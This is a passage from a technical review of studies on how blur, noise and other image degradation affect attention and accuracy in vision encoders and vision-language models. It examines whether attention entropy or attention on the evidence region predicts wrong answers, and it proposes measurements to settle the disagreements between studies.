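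The missing measurement is not difficult to make. *Correlates of Image Memorability in Vision Encoders* (2025) has already computed attention entropy layer by layer in CLIP and SigLIP2, though to study which images people remember. It used the class token's attention. For a vision-language model that passes patch vectors to the connector, attention from the patches is more relevant. For an encoder with $n$ patches, the share that the evidence region $E$ receives is

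$$r_E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in E}\alpha_{ij}$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from patch $i$ to patch $j$. If attention is uniform, $r_E$ equals the region's share of the patches. An investigator can compute $r_E$ for each head and layer on the clean and degraded images, with the sinks removed from both. If $r_E$ falls under whole-image blur but not when the same blur covers only the evidence region, the effect depends on what happens to the surrounding patches. If it falls equally in both cases, damage to the region itself is probably enough to explain the change.

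## What degradation does to the language model's attention to the image

The language model's attention to the image can depend on the question, so degradation could make the evidence harder to find as well as damage the evidence itself. The two main published results seem to conflict. Xing and colleagues report that attention becomes more concentrated as images get worse. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing by Contrastive Attention*, link spread-out attention to lower accuracy and attribute this to what they call visual noise.

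### Sharper attention on worse images

Xing and colleagues applied Gaussian noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog to the images of several benchmarks. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, they computed the entropy of relative attention, which is the attention map for the question divided by the map for a generic prompt. The entropy was generally lower on degraded images and fell further as severity rose. They suggest that degradation can help a model focus on the regions that matter, which would explain why some scores rise on degraded images. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the ScienceQA figures cover only the questions with images.

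| Image | LLaVA-1.5-7B, ScienceQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B, TextVQA | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ScienceQA | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 64.85 | 58.18 | 79.28 | 77.89 |
| Gaussian noise | 65.59 | 56.53 | 75.81 | 65.50 |
| Motion blur | 65.05 | 54.33 | 75.81 | 61.39 |
| Defocus blur | 65.20 | 54.13 | 75.66 | 54.18 |
| Snow | 63.46 | 53.24 | 75.41 | 64.61 |
| Fog | 63.51 | 57.13 | 77.54 | 73.69 |

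LLaVA's largest gain on ScienceQA is 0.74 points, under noise. The accuracy percentages are consistent with the 2,017 image questions in the benchmark's standard test set, where this gain equals 15 more correct answers. A net gain of 15 exceeds 1.96 standard errors only if at most 58 answers, about 3% of the set, switched between right and wrong. Snow and fog each lowered accuracy by more than a point, and the average over all five degradations (64.6%) is slightly below the clean score.

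The evidence for a gain is stronger on MathVista, a benchmark of maths problems with figures. LLaVA-1.5 improved there under all five degradations, by an average of 1.1 points from a clean score of 23.3%. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B did not improve on any benchmark, and its accuracy on TextVQA fell by almost 24 points under defocus blur.

LLaVA's accuracy fell under every degradation on TextVQA, where sharper attention should help if it helps at all, because the answers often depend on a few words in a small part of the picture. The evidence for sharper attention comes from ScienceQA, the only benchmark on which Xing and colleagues measured entropy. No degradation changed LLaVA's accuracy there by more than 1.4 points.

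Some of the fog rows probably contain clean images or clean results by mistake. For Phi-3-Vision on MathVista, the fog row matches the clean row in all 13 scores, one overall and twelve for separate tasks and skills. The other four degradations lowered the overall score from 45.2% by 3 to 13 points. The fog and clean rows also match on MMMU, and on both benchmarks for Phi-3.5-Vision. A less likely explanation is that the fog was light enough to leave most answers unchanged.

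Xing and colleagues also used the logit lens, which decodes a layer's internal state into the words the model would predict if that layer were the last. For one picture of a germinating plant, the state at the 50th image token decoded to "plants" when the image was noisy and to irrelevant words when it was clean. They acknowledge that the method does not directly measure visual understanding. An example from one of 576 image tokens is also weak evidence that noise improves that understanding.

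### The denominator moves too

The entropy of relative attention can fall even if the question map stays the same, because the generic map comes from the same degraded image and can change. Suppose the question map in the four-patch example stays at 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, with the evidence in the first patch. The generic map starts with the same values and becomes uniform when the image is degraded.

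| | Clean | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Question map | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Generic map | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Ratio | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Ratio, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Entropy of the rescaled ratio (nats) | 1.39 | 1.33 |

The only change is in how the model attends when it has to describe the picture, but this makes attention seem to have become more concentrated, and on the right patch. Dividing both question maps by the clean generic map avoids this error here, since the result is 1.39 nats both times.

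Xing and colleagues don't state whether they rescaled the ratios before computing entropy. Without rescaling, the value in the same example again falls, from 0 to −0.22, although a negative value has no meaning as an entropy.

Degradation plausibly flattens the generic map. Blur and fog weaken the contrasts that make an object stand out, so the model's attention might spread more evenly across the image when it is asked for a description. Heavier damage would flatten the map further, which would also reproduce the trend with severity.

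Some evidence suggests the effect would be small. Ge and colleagues found that the generic map is close to uniform on clean images, with a KL divergence from uniform of 0.147 nats, compared with 0.812 for the question map. However, the clean generic map in the example is only 0.05 nats from uniform, so a large departure from uniform isn't necessary. *AgilePruner* (2026) applied 15 corruptions to the images of MME, a general benchmark, and measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in a set of features. Effective rank changed by an average of 2.8 at severity 1 and 4.1 at severity 3, a small fraction of its normal variation. This suggests that features stay diverse under moderate damage, but effective rank doesn't measure attention.

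Relative attention could also seem to spread out if snow made the generic map less uniform while the question map did not change. The published entropies therefore don't establish that the question map sharpened, though it may have.

### Restoration and test-time tuning

Xing and colleagues then tested whether restoring the degraded images recovers the lost accuracy. They used existing restoration models, some based on transformers and some on diffusion, which generates missing detail. On TextVQA images with motion blur, a transformer-based restorer raised accuracy from 54.33% to 56.77% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 61.39% to 70.33% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It slightly lowered both models' accuracy on images with defocus blur. Diffusion-based restoration of motion-blurred images cut Qwen's accuracy to 38.29%, possibly because generated detail can turn blurred letters into wrong ones.

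They conclude that restoration models optimise for how an image looks to people, not for what a vision-language model needs. The TextVQA results fit this, but other results look like processing failures. Qwen scored 0.00% on ScienceQA's image questions after every kind of restoration, although random guessing on multiple-choice questions would get some right. For all five degradations, LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 31.0% on MMMU after transformer-based restoration and 33.1% after diffusion-based restoration. Five different kinds of damage are unlikely to produce identical scores unless the restored images had little or no influence on the answers.

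Their own remedy, Visual-Quality Test-Time Tuning, lets the model adjust the sharpness of its input:

$$v'=(1+b)\,v-b\,(v*K_\sigma)$$

Here $v$ is the image, $v*K_\sigma$ is a Gaussian-blurred copy, and the method learns $b$ and $\sigma$. A positive $b$ sharpens the image and a negative one blurs it. The method also trains small additions to the first two layers of the vision encoder. It aims to make the predicted answer more certain, whether or not that answer is correct.

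LLaVA-1.5 improved from 64.85% to 65.44% on ScienceQA, from 58.18% to 58.66% on TextVQA and from 28.7% to 31.4% on MMMU. The starting scores match those for clean images, so these gains do not appear to be recoveries from degradation. A consistently negative $b$ would be evidence that the models preferred blurrier images, but the accuracies alone don't show which way $b$ moved.

### Spread-out attention in complex scenes

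Ge and colleagues use "visual noise" to mean visual complexity, such as a shelf full of colourful bottles, not sensor noise. They measured texture complexity as the share of pixels that an edge detector marks, and colour complexity as the entropy of the hues. Both measures rose with attention entropy. As attention entropy rose from 5.1 to 6.8, accuracy fell from about 76% to 65%.

This comparison uses different undamaged pictures, whereas Xing and colleagues compare copies of the same picture. A crowded shelf has smaller labels and more objects that resemble the target, which could make a question harder regardless of how the model distributes its attention. Lower accuracy at higher entropy is therefore weak evidence that dispersed attention causes errors.

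The entropy values also don't fit the stated settings. The formula uses natural logarithms, and the stated input sizes give 256 image tokens for Qwen2.5-VL and 576 for LLaVA-1.5. The highest possible entropies are therefore 5.55 and 6.36 nats, both below the reported 6.8. If the values are in bits, they are equivalent to attention spread evenly over 34 to 111 tokens, which is possible for either model. If the images were larger than stated, the extra tokens would raise entropy on their own, and part of the link between entropy and accuracy could reflect image size.

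If the correlation extends to degraded images, blur and fog should lower attention entropy because they erase edges, while noise should raise it by adding edges and stray hues. Xing and colleagues report lower entropy for both blur and noise, which fits the prediction for blur but not for noise. The prediction for blur also suggests that attention may concentrate because a blurred image has fewer details to attract it. The bus might then get a larger share of attention even though its number has become unreadable.

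To reduce the effect of clutter, Ge and colleagues developed CARVE, which runs the model three times. The first two runs produce a generic map $A^{(G)}$ and a question map $A^{(Q)}$. For each image token $i$, CARVE then computes

$$\hat A_i=\frac{A_i^{(Q)}}{A_i^{(G)}+\lambda},\qquad \lambda=0.05$$

It combines these maps over several layers, keeps the highest-scoring regions, masks the rest and enlarges what remains for the third run. The constant $\lambda$ prevents a tiny denominator from producing a huge ratio. But the average weight in a map of 256 tokens is at most 0.004, so unless the maps are rescaled first, $\lambda$ is larger than the generic map's weights almost everywhere. The division would then mainly affect a few tokens with very large weights, such as sinks.

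The gains are largest on questions about small details. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 38.7% to 66.5% on V\*, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 75.0% to 81.9% on TextVQA. The same Qwen model gained only 1.3 points on ScienceQA, where outside knowledge matters more.

Much of CARVE's improvement probably comes from enlarging the relevant part of the image. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on TextVQA, the best version of Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues' cropping method raised accuracy from 47.8% to 56.1%, while CARVE raised it to 58.2%. Cropping without masking therefore achieved about 8 of CARVE's 10 points of improvement.

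Ge and colleagues also tried changing the attention weights directly, without masking or enlarging anything. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on TextVQA from 75.0% to 77.1%, while the full method raised it to 82.0%. Enlarging the text therefore helped much more than redirecting attention alone. However, the images were clean, so the text was still there to enlarge.

### From image to text

A model could also attend less to the image as a whole. In the vision encoder, lowering every patch's score by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged. In the language model, text tokens usually compete in the same softmax, so an equal fall across the image reduces the image attention share $S$. If every image token's score falls by $\delta$, the new share is

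$$S'=\frac{S\,e^{-\delta}}{S\,e^{-\delta}+1-S}$$

With $S=0.20$ and $\delta=0.5$, the share drops to 0.13. The map within the image keeps the same shape, so its entropy and the share inside the evidence region stay the same.

No published study seems to have compared $S$ on clean and degraded images. The closest evidence is about whether a model's answer follows the image or the text. *Which Source Wins?* gave six open-weight models an image and a text that supported different answers, then degraded one source at a time. In its arithmetic sets, the image shows one written problem and the text contains another. In its set of 229 chart conflicts, a chart and a written report support different answers to the same question.

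The heaviest image degradation combined blur with a radius of 3 pixels, noise with a standard deviation of 25 (on a scale to 255) and a 30% cut in contrast. The heaviest text degradation deleted or replaced about 35% of characters other than spaces. The study measured preference with the margin

$$m=\frac{1}{|a_T|}\log p(a_T)-\frac{1}{|a_I|}\log p(a_I)$$

where $a_T$ and $a_I$ are the answers that the text and image support, and $|a|$ is an answer's length in tokens. Dividing by length reduces the advantage of short answers. The table gives the median shift in this margin towards the source that stayed clean, in nats per token, for four of the models. GSM8K is the larger arithmetic set.

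| Model | GSM8K, image degraded | GSM8K, text degraded | Charts, image degraded | Charts, text degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 1.01 | 3.24 | 1.78 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.75 | 1.51 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 1.59 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.75 | 4.84 | 7.38 | 4.48 |

Every shift is towards the clean source, but its size depends heavily on the task. LLaVA-OneVision hardly shifted when the picture of an arithmetic problem became harder to read. On charts, its shift multiplied the ratio of the two answers' per-token probabilities by about 16. Five of the six models shifted more when the text was degraded on the arithmetic sets, and all six shifted more when the image was degraded on the charts.

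The two degradations may not be equally severe, so *Which Source Wins?* also divided the shifts by how much each degradation lowered accuracy when the model had only the degraded source. The pattern remained, with five of six models in one direction on arithmetic and all six in the other on charts. It also held when a plain picture of a table replaced each chart, so it does not require bars and axes.

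Two proprietary models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, behaved similarly on the charts. They mostly followed the chart when it was lightly degraded, then shifted sharply to the report as the damage increased. Image damage may matter more for charts and tables because the model has to find the right value by its position, whereas the report states its figures in words. But the arithmetic and chart sets differ in several ways, so this explanation remains untested.

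These results support a shift in reliance towards text, at least for charts, but they don't show that attention moved. Barua and colleagues' fitted equation produces a similar shift towards text even with fixed weights on image and text, because a damaged image contributes weaker evidence. The margin also doesn't always match the generated answer. It favoured the source that the answer followed in 75.4% of the arithmetic trials with a clear choice.

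Measuring $S$ in the same experiment would separate the two explanations, but differences in token count could distort the comparison. Deleting and replacing characters tends to split words into more tokens, while blur leaves the number of image tokens unchanged, so damaged text could gain attention through its extra tokens. Differences in answer length could also distort it, since *IKOD* (2025) found that the image attention share fell by 53% in InternVL3 and by 80% in LLaVA-OneVision from the beginning to the end of a generated answer.

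A model can be trained to keep its attention similar on damaged and clean images. *CrystaL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of intact and corrupted images. It added latent tokens, which are extra positions where the model can store visual information before it answers, and copied the tokens' states from the intact run into the corrupted one. One term in the training loss penalized differences between the two runs in how the answer attended to these tokens.

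In *CrystaL*, the trained model averaged 72.0% over six benchmark scores, compared with 67.7% for the original model. When the penalty also covered attention to the image tokens, the average was 70.1%. This is consistent with the idea that an attention map from a clean image is a poor target for a blurred one, where the same patches contain less detail. However, the benchmarks did not test degraded images, and the training changed several things at once, so the result only illustrates the idea.

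### Robots and audio-visual models

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, can fail badly on degraded images. *StableVLA* (2026) reports success rates in simulation under common image corruptions. On one set of spatial tasks, success fell from 72.2% on clean images to 38.6% under Gaussian blur at severity 3 and to zero at severity 5. On object tasks, it fell from 96.0% to 93.0% at severity 3 and 20.2% at severity 5. On another benchmark, CALVIN, the score stayed between 0.44 and 0.47 under every level of noise, blur and fog listed.

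*Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) reports that a restorer trained for the job kept success rates close to those on clean images, even under severe corruption and without retraining the robot model. The general-purpose restorers in Xing and colleagues' tests did worse. The problem may therefore lie less in restoration itself than in how well the restorer suits the damage and the task.

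Changes in a robot's actions aren't always harmful. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) blurred the stored images that navigation models use as memory. One model, CorrectNav, often chose different actions as a result, but its success rate held up best when only the current image was available.

None of this work measures attention under natural degradation, and there appears to be no such measurement for vision-language-action models. The closest attention maps are in *VLAGuard* (2026), where a robot model's attention stayed on an adversarial patch from the first step, with little on the gripper or the target. An attacker designed that patch, so the maps don't show how blur or dust would affect attention. *Action QFormer* (2026) examines attention drift caused by training on robot actions rather than by poor images.

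The same gap exists for audio-visual language models. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) tracked attention to sound and video, apparently without degrading either. Audio tokens received 40–50% of attention in the first few layers and almost none later, while the share for video tokens rose to 20–40% in the middle layers. *Listening without Looking* (2025) replaced the images with blank or noisy ones and found that a captioning model's output barely changed, but it did not measure attention.

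*AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025) comes closest to measuring how degradation changes a language model's attention to the image. When both sound and video were corrupted, attention from audio to visual tokens rose from 13.09 to 20.04 over 100 steps. However, the model tested was a recognition model, not a language model, and a method called READ was adjusting its attention weights during the test. The rise therefore combines the effects of the corruption and the adjustment.

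### Why the results differ

The claims that attention sharpens and that it spreads out can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. Ge and colleagues measure how entropy varies with the content of undamaged scenes, while Xing and colleagues measure how it changes when the same scene is damaged. Damage can remove clutter along with evidence, so blur could concentrate attention and lower accuracy at the same time.

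The next most important difference is probably the measure. Ge and colleagues correlate accuracy with the entropy of the question map, while Xing and colleagues use the entropy of a ratio whose denominator also changes. A new attention sink could lower the question map's entropy without adding any attention to the evidence, but it would largely cancel out in the ratio.

The two studies may also have used different layers. Ge and colleagues average entropy over a range of layers, while Xing and colleagues don't specify which layer their maps come from. Ge and colleagues and *DICA* both found that entropy falls with depth, and *DICA* also found sudden rises during generation in LLaVA-1.5. In CARVE, maps from layers 10 to 15 left Qwen2.5-VL-7B's TextVQA accuracy at 75.0%, while maps from layers 20 to 25 raised it to 81.7%. An average over many layers could therefore miss a change in the layers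 that locate the evidence.

LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels, which may make small text illegible before any degradation. If the model can read little text in the clean image, blur can't reduce its accuracy much. That would help explain why defocus blur lowered its TextVQA accuracy by 4 points and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's by 24. LLaVA-1.5's attention may therefore be a poor guide to what blur does to a model that reads text well.

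The most direct test would use questions about small text, where accuracy falls clearly, and run both models on clean and degraded copies of the same images. An investigator would record the image attention share, the entropy of the question map and the share of attention on the evidence for each layer, keeping the generic map separate. Lower entropy with a larger evidence share would support Xing and colleagues' interpretation. If entropy fell but the evidence share did not rise, attention would have become more concentrated without shifting toward the evidence.

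## Testing whether attention predicts wrong answers

A change in attention can explain a model's errors on degraded images only if it differs between the answers that become wrong and those that stay right. Mann and colleagues use the term "Attention–Confidence Assumption" for the common belief that an answer is more trustworthy when the model's attention is concentrated on the relevant region. This is a stronger claim than that models need attention to answer, because it requires the shape of the attention map to differ between right and wrong answers. Most of the evidence for and against it comes from undegraded images.

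### Invented objects and scattered attention

Image descriptions provide the best support for the assumption. Li and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe photographs from COCO, a collection with labelled objects, and used the labels to identify which objects the model had hallucinated, or invented. Attention entropy was higher on average for the hallucinated words than for the words naming real objects (p < 0.01). In one description, attention for "computer" was concentrated on the computer, but for a hallucinated "potted plant" it was scattered across the image.

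The 30% of words with the lowest image attention share also included markedly more hallucinations than the rest. Li and colleagues' unnormalised entropy usually falls as that share falls, so the entropy result may understate the difference in how widely attention was spread.

*Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports both differences in MiniGPT-4, an older model, on 500 COCO photographs. In each layer, the researchers took the largest weight that any head gave to each image token and computed the entropy of the resulting map. The entropy was higher for hallucinated words, and every head gave the image less attention for those words. As with an averaged map, this entropy can also rise when sharply focused heads attend to different parts of the image.

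They then switched off 15% of the heads in every layer of LLaVA-7B. Removing the heads that attended most to the image roughly doubled the hallucination rate. Removing those that attended least lowered it, but the descriptions also became shorter and their F1 score dropped. Shorter descriptions have fewer chances to include an invented object, so part of the reduction in hallucinations may not come from better use of the image.

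*Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) also reports that attention is compact for real objects and diffuse for hallucinated ones, and criticises detectors that use only the total attention on the image. *PAS* (2025) finds that models attend more to the text they have already written when they produce hallucinated words.

Word position could account for part of this pattern. Attention to the image falls as a description gets longer, and in Li and colleagues' data, hallucinations mostly came late. Late words would then tend to have low image attention and be hallucinated more often, even if neither caused the other. Comparing real and hallucinated objects at the same position would remove this problem. *Same Attention, Different Truths* found comparable image attention for real and hallucinated objects in layers 20 to 27, and concluded that too little visual attention is not the cause of object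 hallucination. Li and colleagues averaged image attention over all layers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

A small p-value also doesn't mean that attention can identify individual errors. Suppose a study has 2,000 real and 400 hallucinated words, and their average entropies differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. That difference is significant at p < 0.001. But if the entropies are normally distributed, the AUROC is only 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

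A more basic difference between hallucinated and misread objects is that a hallucinated object, such as the invented plant, has no location in the image, so the model has no correct region to attend to. The bus number is in the image, so the model can attend to the right region even when it misreads the number. Scattered attention may therefore be a much stronger sign that an object is absent than that the model has misread something present.

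### Near-zero correlations

Mann and colleagues tested the assumption mostly on questions with definite answers, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same main results and is by largely the same team, so the two papers amount to one body of evidence.

The pooled data contained 3,090 items: 1,000 from the adversarial version of POPE, 2,000 about counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended prompts. Correctness correlated at −0.012 with attention entropy (95% interval −0.047 to 0.024) and at 0.001 with the number of extra clusters (−0.034 to 0.036). Even at the ends of these intervals, either measure would predict correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.53, assuming normally distributed scores.

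The next table gives the AUROC of several predictors on POPE. Mann and colleagues used separate questions to choose the layer for the hidden-state probe.

| Predictor of a correct answer | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy and clusters | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
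| Hidden-state probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Entropy and cluster counts discard most of the information in an attention map, so Mann and colleagues also trained a small neural network on LLaVA's complete maps from all 32 layers. It reached an AUROC of 0.725, so the maps contain some information about whether an answer is correct. The network could have learned which objects or parts of the image tend to go with errors, so this result doesn't show that answers are more trustworthy when attention is focused. The AUROC may underestimate how much information the maps contain, because each question's maps contained 18,432 numbers and the POPE set had only 1,000 questions for training and testing.

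On TextVQA, which is closer to the bus question, the probability of the answer scored higher than the hidden-state probe for PaliGemma (0.859 against 0.806), but the probe scored higher for Qwen2-VL (0.852 against 0.774). Some figures for the 90 open-ended prompts look unreliable. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, the probe's scores on these prompts match its POPE scores to three decimal places for all three models, and its score for PaliGemma is 0.738, while the other paper reports 0.834.

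Part of the near-zero correlation could come from how Mann and colleagues built the maps. They averaged over heads, which can hide the few heads that locate objects, and they describe no correction for attention sinks. In one of their examples, PaliGemma wrongly answered that a dog was not wearing a collar, although its attention seemed sharply focused on the dog. The map's entropy was 0.321 nats, equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 1.4 image tokens. A dog usually covers more than that, so a sink may have dominated the map. When they kept only the heads that contributed most to the output, attention features explained up to 8% of the variance in correctness for PaliGemma, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28, but less than 1% for the other two models.

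Opposite patterns in different cases could also cancel out. In individual cases, Mann and colleagues found sharp attention on the right object in about 15% of LLaVA's failures. They found scattered attention in about 22% of its correct answers, mostly to questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?" Focused attention might therefore help with only some questions. But attention entropy did no better than chance on POPE, which asks only whether an object is present, so mixed question types can't fully explain the result.

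### How attention can be necessary but uninformative

In the masking test, hiding the most attended 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points. Mann and colleagues conclude that attention is causally necessary even though its shape doesn't predict correctness. They report no comparison with masking random patches, so some of the loss may come simply from hiding almost a third of the image.

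The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Suppose a model attends to the bus number equally sharply in 100 photographs and reads 70 of the numbers correctly. Attention can't predict which 70, because it is the same every time. But if a researcher blocks that attention, accuracy might fall to 10%, because the model now gets no information from the bus number, which never happened in the original 100 cases.

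Errors can arise after attention has collected the content. Mann and colleagues measured at each layer how far the correct answer led its strongest competitor. At the layer where each model integrated visual information most strongly, the feed-forward networks accounted for 48% (PaliGemma) to 82% (LLaVA) of the growth in that lead. In one counting example, LLaVA's attention formed three clusters in a picture of three baseball players, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 92%.

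This is also why the result may not hold for degraded images. If blur makes the model fail to locate the bus in some photographs but not in others, attention will vary more than it did on clean images. It could then predict errors that it did not predict before.

### The right region and the wrong answer

Entropy ignores location, so a better test is whether attention falls on the evidence. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced relative attention, ran this test on TextVQA. They divided the attention in the answer's box by the attention in an average box of the same size, and found that this ratio was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

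To find out why the models failed, the researchers sorted the questions by the size of the answer's box. They then gave each model an enlarged crop of the box along with the full image. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the crop.

| Model | Box under 0.5% of the image | 0.5% to 5% | 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 → 69.6 | 30.6 → 61.6 | 45.3 → 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.4 → 70.0 | 47.7 → 65.4 | 50.7 → 57.0 |
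| Qwen-VL | 56.4 → 70.4 | 65.1 → 75.5 | 68.6 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.6 | 72.8 → 81.3 | 69.2 → 71.7 |

The crop helped most when the answer was small. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models, all from 2024 or earlier, attend to the right place but can't make out small details. The crop both enlarges the answer and points to it, so its benefit alone doesn't establish this. The conclusion therefore depends on the attention ratio. That ratio is an average, so it can be high for wrong answers even if the model barely attended to the evidence in some of them.

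The automatic crops suggest that this happens. On average, weighting each group by its number of questions, hand-drawn crops raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by about 17 points, while crops chosen from its own attention raised it by only about 7. The automatic crops were often wider than the answer's box, which may explain some of the shortfall, but in other cases attention probably missed the answer.

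Attention-based cropping helped most when questions depended on fine detail. On V\*, where the objects are small, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 42.4% to 62.3%. On three benchmarks with mostly large objects, the gain was 0.5 to 1.7 points. Questions about counting and relations benefited little, since they often depend on several regions and the method crops only one.

Liu and colleagues studied newer models and drew a different conclusion. They used VisualCoT, a dataset in which people marked the evidence for each answer. The models' deep layers attended much more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues call this "seeing but not believing" and argue that models often find the evidence without using it.

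Their remedy is to make the evidence stand out instead of enlarging it. They use about 100 marked examples to find the 10% of layers whose attention best matches the evidence. For a new image, they average the attention from those layers, remove isolated peaks and smooth the map. They then darken the rest of the image:

$$I'_p = \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,e_p\big)\,I_p$$

where $I_p$ is the original value of pixel $p$, $e_p$ is its smoothed attention score, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A pixel with a score of 1 is unchanged, and one with a score of 0 loses half its brightness.

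Liu and colleagues tested this on eight models, using four sets of questions about text in documents and photographs. The four Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models, whose highlights came from their own attention, gained 4.6 to 6.5 points in exact-match accuracy. Instructing them to attend to the visual evidence without highlighting it changed their accuracy by less than 1 point. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, 11.1 points. But memory problems prevented Liu and colleagues from extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, so they used highlights from Qwen2.5-VL instead. The gains for LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 therefore don't show that those models had found the evidence themselves.

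*Magnifying What Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that read text rendered as images. Attention on the evidence rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers for both right and wrong answers, though it was slightly lower for wrong answers, most visibly in the GLM family. These average curves show that wrong answers often come with attention on the evidence, but measuring how well the evidence share separates individual right and wrong answers would require an AUROC.

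Liu and colleagues also tested highlighting on degraded TextVQA images with LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Highlighting raised accuracy by 16.4 points with 60% noise and by 25.8 points with 30% of the patches masked, which more than tripled the score. It adds no detail to the text, so the text was probably still legible in most of the images where highlighting corrected the answer. But the highlights again came from Qwen2.5-VL, so LLaVA-NeXT's own attention may have been in the wrong place.

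### Detail that a crop can and cannot recover

Models can lose detail when they shrink an image and divide it into tokens. Cropping can recover this detail because it is still in the original photograph. Suppose a photograph is 3,584 pixels wide and the strokes and gaps of the bus number repeat every 16 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the image to 336 pixels wide, which leaves 1.5 pixels per repeat. A pattern needs at least two pixels per repeat to survive, so the digits disappear. A crop 672 pixels wide shrinks only by half, which leaves 8 pixels per repeat and makes the number readable.

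Blur removes detail from the photograph itself. With $\sigma = 5$ pixels, this pattern keeps about 15% of its contrast. Enlarging a crop doesn't change that, because it multiplies $\sigma$ and the repeat length by the same factor, but a model might still read such faint digits once they cover more tokens. With $\sigma = 10$, only 0.04% of the contrast is left. This is less than one step in an image with 256 brightness levels, so saving the blurred image erases the pattern.

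Cropping can therefore help to identify the causes of errors on degraded images. If an enlarged crop of the blurred photograph corrects the answer, the number was still legible and the model failed to find or resolve it. If the answer stays wrong, the blur may have erased the number, though the model may also have misread what was left. The crop has to come from the degraded image, because an investigator who blurs images after resizing and then crops the original photograph would show the model sharp digits.

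### Image attention and misleading text

If errors come from a shift towards the text, they should be more common when the image attention share is low. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, tested this with misleading documents. They asked four open-weight models 2,000 questions about photographs, such as "What color is the bus?" Each question came with a short document containing either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. With the correct documents, the models were 92.5% to 94.2% accurate. When the models had to choose between the image's answer and a false document's claim, the share of cases in which they followed the document ranged from 35% for InternVL3-8B to 70% for a LLaVA model with 0.5 billion parameters.

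Basavaraj and Chandel measured the image attention share at the last prompt token, leaving out the tokens before the image because they often include sinks. Among questions with false documents, a low share predicted that the model would follow the document. The AUROC was 0.69 for InternVL3, 0.71 for LLaVA-1.6-7B, and 0.77 for both Qwen2-VL-7B and the small LLaVA model. These scores are much better than those for entropy in Mann and colleagues' tests, although predicting which source a model follows may be easier than predicting whether it is right.

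Contrary to what these scores might suggest, the average share of attention on the image in the last third of InternVL3's and Qwen2-VL's layers was about 4 percentage points higher when the document was false than when it was correct. So a condition can raise average attention to the image even though, within that condition, the answers with the least image attention are the most likely to be wrong. The same could happen with blur, so comparing only the clean and degraded averages could be misleading.

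Other differences between the questions may have contributed to the prediction. A longer document adds text tokens, which lowers the image share, and it may also be more persuasive. Some models also prefer certain answers regardless of the source. Basavaraj and Chandel tested this with matched pairs, such as a red bus with a document that calls it blue and a blue bus with a document that calls it red. In 28% to 41% of pairs, the model gave the same answer both times. One of those two answers counts as following the text, even though the model may only have preferred that answer.

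Basavaraj and Chandel treat attention as a correlate and draw no causal conclusion from it. Their attention comparison changed the document but not the image, so it does not show whether blur lowers the share of attention on the image. In a separate analysis that included blurred images, they estimated how strongly each model weighted evidence from the text and from the image. The two LLaVA models gave text 1.2 to 1.3 times the weight of the image, while InternVL3 gave it 0.7 times. These weights measure each source's effect on the answer and can differ from attention weights.

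False documents also misled a more capable model in the same study. On 500 of the questions, the accuracy of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a proprietary Google model, fell from 96.8% to 60.2%. Its attention weights are not available.

### A test for degraded images

The simplest test is to pool all the degraded images and check whether answers with high attention entropy are more often wrong, but this can show a strong relationship where there is none. In the following invented example, a model answers 100 questions with mildly degraded images and 100 with heavily degraded ones.

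| Severity | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 18 of 20 right (90%) |
| Heavy | 10 of 20 right (50%) | 40 of 80 right (50%) |
| Pooled | 82 of 100 right (82%) | 58 of 100 right (58%) |

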